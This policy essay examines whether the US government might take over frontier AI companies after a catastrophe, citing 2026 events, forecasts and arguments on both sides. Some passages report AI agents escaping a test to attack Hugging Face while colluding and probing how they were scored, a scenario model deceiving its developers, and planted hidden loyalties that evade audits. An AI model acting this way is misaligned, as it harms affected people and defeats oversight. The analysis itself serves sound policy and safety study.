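In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company voluntarily limited access to selected technology firms and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. By early June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, although the government did not yet have any formal say over such releases.

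Mythos also prompted the White House to draft an executive order that would let developers volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House canceled the signing about three hours beforehand, after his former AI adviser David Sacks called to tell him the industry feared that voluntary review would become licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that without a settled process, the country would respond to its first serious AI-enabled attack with whatever a White House under immense pressure could devise, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

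Trump signed a shorter version on June 2. It cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 and kept a sentence stating that it did not authorize any mandatory licence. Lawfare reported that OpenAI and Anthropic praised the order. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* predicted that a major AI-enabled breach would probably reopen the debate over mandatory review. The government went beyond voluntary review ten days later, without such a breach.

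On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order suspending access to two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly sold version, Fable 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. The company could comply only by switching both off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, and officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It said it would support a legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

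The Commerce Department let a limited group of trusted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and to work with officials on how it would release future models, so a temporary order against two existing models led to a continuing arrangement. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

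The order influenced other developers too. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, then received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing without an act of Congress. It accepts, however, that another president might have acted similarly against Mythos. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary testing framework in early August but kept it secret, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,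 noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Government ownership entered the debate for reasons that had little to do with safety. On June 5, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and he later spoke of "giving back something to the public". OpenAI had been promoting a version since early 2025 in which it would donate shares to a public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half of each company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not in talks about a stake. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered 5%, worth about $42.6 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) ridicules the offer as a payment to avoid political attack. None of these proposals would merge the companies.

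The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came closest to the kind of accident that might precede a disaster. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test attacked the company's real systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Nobody seized the agents or the computers they ran on, but on November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*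 (2026).

### What the companies and their staff expect

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on October 9 that the executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders thought it would happen within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable.

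The planners assumed that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly after such an event, but that divisions within the party, an economy dependent on AI investment and freely downloadable models would hinder them. The proposals Curi mentions include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory "kill switch", but not nationalization. This is weak evidence that nationalization won't happen, because companies plan for bills that have already been proposed, and the proposals after a disaster might be different. The companies also hope to shape the response in advance, mainly by educating members of Congress.

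On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

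This debate matters for a takeover because the government's new powers apply mainly when a company releases a model. If a company never sells its best model, officials cannot delay its launch or cut off foreign customers. But an unreleased model can still escape or attack someone, as some did at Hugging Face. If one caused a disaster, the government would have a strong reason to demand a say in training and internal use, which would bring it much closer to a takeover than anything it did in 2026.

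### Would a disaster change the pattern?

The government's responses in 2026 were quick and intrusive considering how little harm had occurred. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product in one evening because of a disputed report of a narrow weakness. Officials would be unlikely to do less after an attack that killed people. They would probably restrict the model involved within hours, and similar models from other companies soon afterwards.

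It is harder to say whether they would go on to take over the developers. One could argue that the government will keep using orders because they work. The June order led Anthropic to an agreement in less than three weeks, at almost no public cost, and also made OpenAI more careful. Officials who can get this much with a letter have little reason to buy the company. The Cairo Review expects ad hoc responses to crises to extend state control further than legislation does.

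But control over releases also has weaknesses that a disaster would expose. It does little about copies of a model that criminals have already stolen, or about models that never leave the laboratory. It also loses value quickly because, as jhallard notes, an existing model falls behind the frontier within about three months. A government that wants lasting influence therefore has to influence the next model. These weaknesses are reasons to control training, computing power and security, but not to take ownership unless a developer runs out of money or refuses to cooperate.

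The government's response would depend partly on what caused the disaster. If criminals had misused a model on public sale, the government could respond with stricter rules on customers and releases. If a developer's own agents had caused the harm, the public would be less willing to let the developer keep control of them, and officials might take over its computers at least until investigators had finished. If the attackers had used a downloadable Chinese model, taking over American developers would not address the cause, although the government might still do it to strengthen the country's defences. The Cairo Review lists other triggers that could bring Washington closer to direct control, including a dangerous jump in capability, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Any of these could coincide with a disaster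 and make a takeover more likely than the disaster would alone.

### Other ways a government could respond

A ban or a long pause would need an act of Congress to be secure. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, but Trump will be president until January 2029, so a law he opposed would need two-thirds of both houses. A pause on releases would be easier, because the Commerce Department could issue orders like the one in June against each new model. The nuclear regulator similarly paused licensing after Three Mile Island without asking Congress. But developers could continue training during such a pause, and by the end might have much stronger models that nobody outside the companies had tested.

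Instead of merging AI companies, the government might break them up. It might separate Google DeepMind from Google's cloud business, for example, or stop cloud companies from owning shares in developers. Congress similarly separated ordinary banking from investment banking in 1933. A break-up through the courts would take much longer than one through Congress. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, and in 2025 a judge refused to make the company sell its browser. A break-up is therefore more plausible as a reform some years after a disaster than as an emergency measure.

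Liability could make AI developers pay for a disaster while leaving them independent. California's suit against OpenAI is an early example, and after a national blackout the claims could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlimited liability made TEPCO insolvent, and the state then had to rescue it because millions of people needed its electricity. American law limits what a nuclear operator has to pay after an accident, but no comparable federal limit protects AI developers, so court rulings could lead to a state-owned AI company that neither Congress nor the president had planned.

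Deadlock is also possible. The administration was divided in May, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risks of frontier models seriously while Sacks helped stop the order, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can still cooperate in a real crisis, as it did in 2008 and during the coronavirus pandemic. In 2008, though, the House of Representatives first rejected the bank rescue on September 29, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had collapsed. If a deadlock after an AI disaster lasted longer, the president would probably rely on existing powers.

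### What forecasts imply

The Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier, a 20% chance that the US government would take control of any US AI company by the end of 2028, already includes takeovers that follow a disaster. It can therefore be split into two parts:

chance of takeover = (chance of disaster × chance of takeover after a disaster) + (chance of no disaster × chance of takeover without one)

Suppose the chance of a takeover without a disaster is 10%, as in the earlier example. If forecasters thought a disaster had a 50% chance of occurring by then, their 20% forecast would imply a 30% chance of a takeover after a disaster, since 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. The implied chance would be 50% if they put the chance of a disaster at 25%, and about 21% if they put it at 90%, as some of the insiders Curi describes might.

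The 10% and the chances of disaster are assumptions, so these results are not forecasts. But they show why someone who expects a disaster soon cannot both accept the 20% figure and believe that a disaster would almost certainly lead to a takeover. The chance of a merger of all the leading developers after a disaster should be even lower, because government control of a single company would be enough for the Metaculus question to resolve as yes.

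## The case that a takeover would lower the risk

Supporters of a takeover argue that if competition led one company to release or run a model that killed people, it and its rivals would probably keep taking similar risks until somebody stopped them. A government in charge of every American frontier developer could halt dangerous training at all of them. It could also bring together safety researchers and computing power now split between rivals, and use its intelligence agencies to guard the model weights. Elected officials, rather than executives who work for shareholders, would decide how much risk the country should accept.

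Each step of the argument depends on an assumption that may be wrong. Supporters also want very different things from a takeover, and some of their plans would lower existential risk much more than others.

### What supporters want

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to making the whole argument. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. But Aschenbrenner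 said he was mainly forecasting, and that the companies might stay private and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He endorsed the project reluctantly, largely because he thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He wanted the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before its rivals did, and to use part of its lead to work on safety.

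Aschenbrenner's forecast has been partly right so far. In 2026 the government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, forced two of its models offline and gained a say in how it releases new ones. But by early December the developers had not merged, and Congress had not funded anything on the scale he described. His forecast runs until 2028, so the rest could still come true. In a LessWrong discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, one contributor thought military and intelligence agencies would inevitably get involved, but found it only plausible that their response would look like nationalization.

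*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the government prepare for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up research into better AI systems. If officials saw signs of one, the paper says, they should halt work on the dangerous system, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. The paper then speculates that the United States "would likely nationalize AI development" and seek an agreement with China and other countries. This takeover would follow a warning sign inside a company, possibly without any public harm.

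Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, proposed a federal "Humane AI Commission" in a 2023 Politico essay, *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. The commission would take control of the most advanced models, and the experts running it would try to keep it out of party politics. Jennings also wants American leadership in AI "for generations to come". Fast Company's *What AI nationalization could really look like* (2026) describes the proposal as loosely modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, which used private companies to run government-owned plants.

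Other supporters worry more about corporate power than about China. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed that Congress turn the research teams of OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if the two companies fail financially (Schneier and Sanders, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). Local or regional bodies would run the companies' computing operations like water or power utilities. The laboratories would cooperate instead of competing through ever larger training runs, and would try to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI. The plan does not involve a disaster, but lawsuits after one could cause the financial failure it requires.

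The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and he objects to the industry's growing role in the "Security State". A year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he suggested using the Defense Production Act to impose contracts that pay the companies almost nothing, which he hoped might eventually move the industry away from military and surveillance work. He admitted that the act may not permit outright nationalization. His plan relies on the armed forces gaining control of data centres, so it would first strengthen the institutions he distrusts.

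These aims lead to different levels of risk. Aschenbrenner's project would still try to build superintelligence as fast as it safely could, and Jennings rejects a pause because he thinks China would benefit. Schneier and Sanders' laboratories would not try to build AGI, but their plan covers only two companies, so Google and others could keep trying to build it.

### Why companies might keep taking risks

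The emergency preparedness paper describes how a company could act recklessly even if its leaders understood the danger. The company's safety team asks for a slowdown because nobody can tell whether a new model is deceiving its testers. The leaders refuse, saying they need the model's help to solve safety problems before a less careful rival builds something equally powerful. The rival's leaders could give the same reason for continuing.

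*The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* (2026) argues that AI systems with dangerous aims probably result from market competition, not from the technology itself. If so, ending the competition would remove much of the danger. But Wasil and colleagues consider it plausible that developers do not know how to control the goals of advanced systems. In that case, a state monopoly would face the same technical problem and could gain at most more time to work on it.

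This step also assumes that the companies would not reform themselves after a disaster. The American nuclear industry reformed itself after Three Mile Island because another accident could have closed every plant. AI companies might have a similar incentive, particularly if customers and insurers began to avoid them. The argument for a takeover is stronger if investigators find that executives knowingly overruled warnings than if they find an honest mistake that every developer now wants to avoid.

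### One authority that could stop everyone

When several companies are training equally dangerous models, a pause by one achieves little. Suppose four companies each have an 80% chance of stopping when they see a serious warning, and each decides independently. The chance that all four stop is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A single authority that was equally cautious would have an 80% chance of stopping all four.

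The advantage disappears if the authority is less cautious than the companies. A government with a 40% chance of heeding the warning would do slightly worse than the four companies acting separately. The advantage also shrinks if the companies tend to make the same decision. After a month of blackouts, they might all be frightened enough to stop, so a takeover would add little at first but matter more a year or two later, when the fear had faded and one company wanted to resume.

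Some people in the industry already doubt that companies can stop on their own. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced systems, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. More than a thousand technology workers have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Neither Anthropic nor the workers called for a takeover, and both proposals extend to other countries, where a US authority's orders would have no direct force.

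### Pooling safety staff and chips

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, describes how a merger might make up for the research speed a company loses by being cautious. In one of its two endings, the leading American company discovers that its best model, which speeds up AI research seventyfold, has been deceiving it. The company replaces it with a model that is much easier to monitor because people can follow its written reasoning. The replacement speeds up research only twentyfold, so a Chinese competitor catches up.

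The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their chips to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times its Chinese competitor's. The leader can now use the slower, safer design and still regain its lead. The other companies' chief executives accept token payments and seats in the merged project instead of fighting in court.

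The scenario illustrates a merger but isn't evidence that one would work. It also suggests that companies may be able to pool staff without merging. Before the merger, the leading company brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely. A disaster could persuade real companies to do the same. Computing power would be harder to share voluntarily, because a company that lent its chips to a rival would give up its main means of competing.

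Pooling lowers the risk only if the project uses its gains to improve safety. In the same ending, the president later rejects a compromise with China and decides to win outright. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, now prefers another approach. Its *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

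### Protecting model weights

A pause lowers the risk much less if someone steals the model. In another scenario from the emergency preparedness paper, an American developer stops work until it has better safeguards. A foreign government, probably helped by an employee, then copies the weights and continues without safeguards. The paper suggests that, to prevent this, the US government could require work on the most dangerous systems to take place in a secure national laboratory, where key staff would need security clearances and the weights would sit on isolated networks.

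Companies have a reason to spend too little on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites a former OpenAI researcher who said that a company with much stronger security would fall behind its rivals, while one with weak security could expect little punishment. A government that controlled all the developers could impose the same security delays on all of them. Its counterintelligence agencies can also watch foreign spies directly.

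Harris and Harris, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. In an earlier investigation, company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most of the companies have improved their security somewhat since then. Many of the sources are anonymous and parts of the published report are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how much was stolen. But there have probably been serious attempts, because the weights are the most valuable files in the industry.

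It is less certain that a government project would be secure soon enough. American data centres contain many Chinese-made components, and Harris and Harris warn that a national project could inherit hidden weaknesses from them. Replacing the suppliers would take years, so a government that merged the developers within weeks of a disaster would have to use the existing data centres. A thief who got inside might find every company's methods in one place.

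The US Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and looks after the country's nuclear weapons, might be able to help. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) suggests that institutions surviving from the wartime project could be useful for AI, though it says the comparison between AI and the bomb breaks down quickly. The department could also guard privately owned models under contract, so the need for state security is a clearer argument for state involvement than for a merger.

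Better security mainly helps prevent misuse by other states and criminals. It would help keep an American project from losing control of its own system only by protecting a lead that the project could use to slow down.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Jennings asks whether AI's "nuclear codes" should belong to company executives who answer to a few billionaires or to a government that answers to its citizens. A catastrophe would harm people who never invested in the companies or agreed to the risk. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*).

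Aschenbrenner argues that the checks on government are more reliable than those on AI companies. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, he writes, whereas the special boards that were supposed to restrain AI companies failed the first time they were tested. His argument assumes that the checks on government would still work on a secret project run in an emergency. He notes that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. Without such safeguards, a takeover could replace one unaccountable group with another.

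Elected officials can also set limits on AI companies without running them. Ackerman considers the limits in a draft bill backed by Anthropic far too generous. Under that bill, regulators would block a model's release only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Congress could choose lower limits. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of each company would go further by giving the government equal representation on the boards so that it could "block decisions that hurt our citizens", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).

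### What a disaster would add

Before a disaster, a president who wanted to slow AI down would have to justify sure economic losses by citing a danger that many voters regard as speculative. Afterwards, voters would have experienced the danger themselves. Aschenbrenner compares this to spring 2020, when Americans went from dismissing the coronavirus to closing much of the country within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of the economy. He calls that response late, crude and blunt, and expects the same of an AI project.

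A disaster might also change why people support nationalization. Much of the present support comes from economic worries. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses lost jobs and the danger of a financial crash. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that people who wanted to nationalize their companies had momentum, and linked this to companies that blame AI for layoffs. A government that took over for these reasons might want the companies to keep growing so that it could share out the profits. After a disaster that killed people, a government would have a clearer mandate for caution.

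However, the public could consent to a takeover without consenting to a slowdown. Harris and Harris expect a serious attack or accident to wake up the national security agencies, which might conclude that the United States must build the most powerful systems before China does. The argument holds only if political leaders commit to slowing AI development while the public still demands it.

The disaster would also provide evidence about which part of the argument is right. If the attackers used stolen weights, the case for state security would be much stronger. If one company had carried on after its rivals agreed to stop, the case for a single authority would be much stronger. If the harmful system came from a military programme, the disaster would count against a takeover. But investigators would probably need months to establish the cause, and the government might act within weeks.

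### Could regulation achieve the same?

Critics reply that regulators could limit risk by ordering pauses and setting security standards while the companies stayed separate. Aschenbrenner accepts that this might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects the situation to change every week during an intelligence explosion. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, while receiving intelligence that China had stolen the current model and was racing ahead. He thinks a bureaucracy designed to write standards could not make such decisions in time, although he is not confident that a government project would make them well.

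The export-control order of June 2026 weakens this reply, because officials forced two models offline in one evening without owning either. But those models were already on the market. To stop a dangerous training run, officials would have to know what was happening inside the company. Wasil and colleagues propose placing inspectors inside the developers, with access to security-relevant information. Their ten main recommendations also include regular interviews with employees and emergency drills, but not a takeover. Inspectors backed by an agency that could stop training immediately would provide much of what Aschenbrenner wants.

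Jennings doubts that access would be enough. He once had access to every part of an image-recognition system, including its code and training data, and never learned how it had matched a boy's face to his father's. This is a good reason to doubt that disclosure rules make AI safe, but a government that owned the system would not understand it any better.

Regulators may also grow too close to the companies they supervise. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom the R Street Institute quotes in an argument against government control, warned that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interest of the existing companies. This pressure could be stronger on a government that ran the industry, because it would be responsible for any failure.

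A takeover has a clearer advantage when officials want to redirect work as well as forbid it. A regulator can block a training run, but it would struggle to make a company put its best researchers on safety or give half its chips to a rival's safety team. Officials who controlled all the developers' budgets could quickly order both.

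## The case that a takeover would raise the risk

A government takeover would let officials order every American frontier developer to speed up training as well as to stop it, and opponents doubt that anyone could refuse. Today a company can refuse a government request, test a rival's model and publish the results, or hire researchers who have fallen out with another developer. A merger would end all of this. Opponents fear that the few people left in charge could use the project to seize power, or could miss a fatal flaw in their system because no outsider could point it out.

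### Losing independent rivals

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make this case in an analysis they wrote for the research non-profit Forethought and updated in March 2025. They describe several ways a single AGI project for the United States and its allies would concentrate power.

A merger would remove the rivals that could expose malpractice, and the merged project would employ most of the people who could recognize it. Developers would also stop competing to convince customers that their systems serve society rather than the company that made them.

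A merger would also weaken the incentive to share advanced AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals that sell a better one. A monopoly has no such rivals, so it loses little by holding its best model back. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to determine how much people can achieve, so they regard poor access as a loss of power. A legislature or newspaper that had to rely on much weaker models would struggle to check the merged project's claims.

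The project would probably also grow closer to the president. Several developers would have to share the limited time a president has for them, while a single project could have all of it, along with the state's money and intelligence. The project and the White House would then be less independent of each other and less able to restrain each other.

Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might only train and test the basic models, while many private companies adapted them and competed to sell the results. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* looks for ways to limit the harm if developers are merged, without taking a position on whether they should be. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would protect the public less than competition between developers does. A competing company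 has to sell good products to survive, but a government that has promised to share its models can change its mind. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

Supporters can also reply that power is concentrating anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that very few organizations will be able to afford frontier projects if their cost climbs to hundreds of billions of dollars, though it accepts that a single partnership would concentrate power further. Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs favour fewer developers, but they think more than one could remain. If training costs $100 billion and the whole market brings in $300 billion, two developers could collect $150 billion each and still make a profit, so a second company would have a reason to enter.

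They find it "very unclear" whether centralization would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They list several ways they could be wrong. For instance, only a single project might be able to protect its weights well enough, or regulators might fail to restrain a race between companies.

Whether a takeover would raise the total risk also depends on how dangerous the technology itself is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover would cut that danger by a fifth but add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the danger starts at 5%, the takeover removes one point and adds two, so the total risk rises by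 one point. If it starts at 20%, the takeover removes four points and the total falls by two. The break-even point is 10%, and Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI systems seize control, from about 7% to 45% depending on the plan, fall on both sides of it. People who agree about a takeover's effects could therefore still disagree about whether it is desirable. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that the cut would be as large as a fifth, because they think regulation could remove much of the pressure to race and they expect China to speed up in response to a merger.

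### How a few people could seize a state

A coup normally needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders, officials who will keep the government running, and many other people who will stand aside. Any of them can refuse. In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI could do the work of these people, making their consent unnecessary. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The leaders of a comparable project might one day need only a few colleagues and a very large number of AI systems.

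One concern in the report is AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A developer might train military systems to obey the head of state, with no exception for unlawful orders. Such a system would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which a human soldier can refuse. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces stayed in their barracks, so the leader might not need to automate the whole army.

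Another concern is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to work as intended while secretly advancing the interests of a person or small group. If engineers used it to help build later systems, those systems might inherit the loyalty and carry it into government offices and the armed forces.

The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most powerful models. A leader with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable the military systems of units that resisted, and one with better strategic advice could outmanoeuvre opponents before they organized. According to the report, chief executives or officials could demand such access for security or productivity reasons that would sound reasonable at the time.

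A government takeover would increase all of these dangers. The people who controlled how the country's best models were trained would also command its army, and no American company would have a comparable model to offer their opponents. However, rival companies might do less to expose hidden loyalties than Forethought hopes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that testers who could not see inside small experimental models rarely detected loyalties that researchers had planted in them, while checks of the training data worked reliably. Rival companies cannot normally see one another's training data, but inspectors with legal access could. *AI Integrity* (2026), which classes hidden loyalties as a form of subversion, recommends that the US government build up its own staff for evaluating models. Those evaluators could help catch a dishonest company or a foreign spy,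 but they would be in a weak position if a model was secretly loyal to their own superiors.

An attempted coup could also end with AI systems taking power for themselves. A participant in an online discussion of the coup report argued that anyone who tries to seize power with AI has to trust the systems to do it, with few humans left to control them, which would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity.

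None of this requires a government to own the developers. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exclusive access already exists in Project Glasswing, the coalition through which Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected organizations. The post accepts that the coalition's intentions seem genuine but argues that exclusive access is still dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it effectively governs the world. If a private company ran that project, its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. The note therefore prefers a government-led project in this scenario, ideally one led by several democracies, though it holds that view weakly and leaves many other considerations aside.

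The same note explains why a company is the least likely kind of developer to reach that position. Its government starts with far more physical power, can monitor its work, and can step in when the company becomes too strong. Nobody inside the country could do the same to the government. Foreign states might threaten war or cut off the supply of chipmaking components, but both would be dangerous.

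Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. In a scenario by Hadshar, the systems of an invented company, Apex AI, become as good as human scientists at AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, so the government depends less on its citizens' work. The president then tries to stop Apex from merging with another developer, but the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse, and the attempt is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to because their systems already shape every major decision.

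In this scenario, the government takes over the industry, and a company gradually gains control of the government's project. A takeover after a disaster could begin the same way. Officials who had to merge several developers within weeks would probably use the leading company's software and managers, because they would have no time to build anything else.

### When the military judges its own models

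Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants thought a military or intelligence agency was almost as likely as not to run a government-led project. Such an agency would want the project's model for its own operations and would also decide whether the model was safe enough to use. Testing would delay a model that the agency's commanders had asked for, and they could overrule the testers.

Recent American policy gives some idea of how they might choose. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to handle difficult trade-offs as if the country were at war, to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and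 certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to the Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

The Navy has made the same trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Daily users of the military's general AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

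These policies mostly concern models that private companies have already trained and tested, so they don't prove that the military would train its own models recklessly. The strategy also promotes competition between small teams rather than central planning, so it doesn't fit a merger well. Because the board cannot waive statutes, Congress could keep it from waiving safety tests by requiring them by law.

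But oversight laws depend on having enough staff to carry them out. More than forty years ago, Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee tests of new weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that staff cuts ordered in 2025 had reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 programmes on its list, though its legal duties stayed the same. The remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know, and warned that weapons could reach the troops with undocumented faults.

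Private developers also have a conflict of interest, because they test models they want to sell. But the government can overrule a company, as it did in June when it forced two Anthropic models offline. If the government built the models, the builders and the inspectors would both answer to the president.

A separate company can also refuse military requests, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In her August ruling for the company, Judge Lin wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", Axios reported. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, which made the alleged fear of sabotage hard to believe. The case required a company with its own lawyers and a reason to sue. An engineer in a national project who objected to the same uses could resign,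 but the project would keep the model.

### Mistakes made in secret

Mistakes would also be harder to notice in a classified project. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a scenario in which the leaders of an AGI project hide their progress because they fear a public backlash and do not want rivals to catch up. Only a few dozen people work on finding out whether the latest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials reads their reports and decides which warnings to take seriously. The officials lack the technical knowledge to judge the evidence, but hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak. If an employee goes public, the president, who already supports the project, sees the employee as a traitor.

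Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that an AI system tries to hide from those it doesn't. Developers can find and fix unhidden failures as they go along, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic if the system is more capable than the people checking it and already has wide access. He therefore wants far more people to look for problems. He suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a developer uses internally, and publishing the developer's argument for why its work is safe. He estimates this would multiply the brainpower spent on checking that argument, and on related safety research, by 10 to 1,000.

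Rivals and criminals would also learn more about what is possible if the project were open. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for fear that it would speed up the race, but changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm from openness, since foreign spies will probably know most of the secrets already, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan Project.

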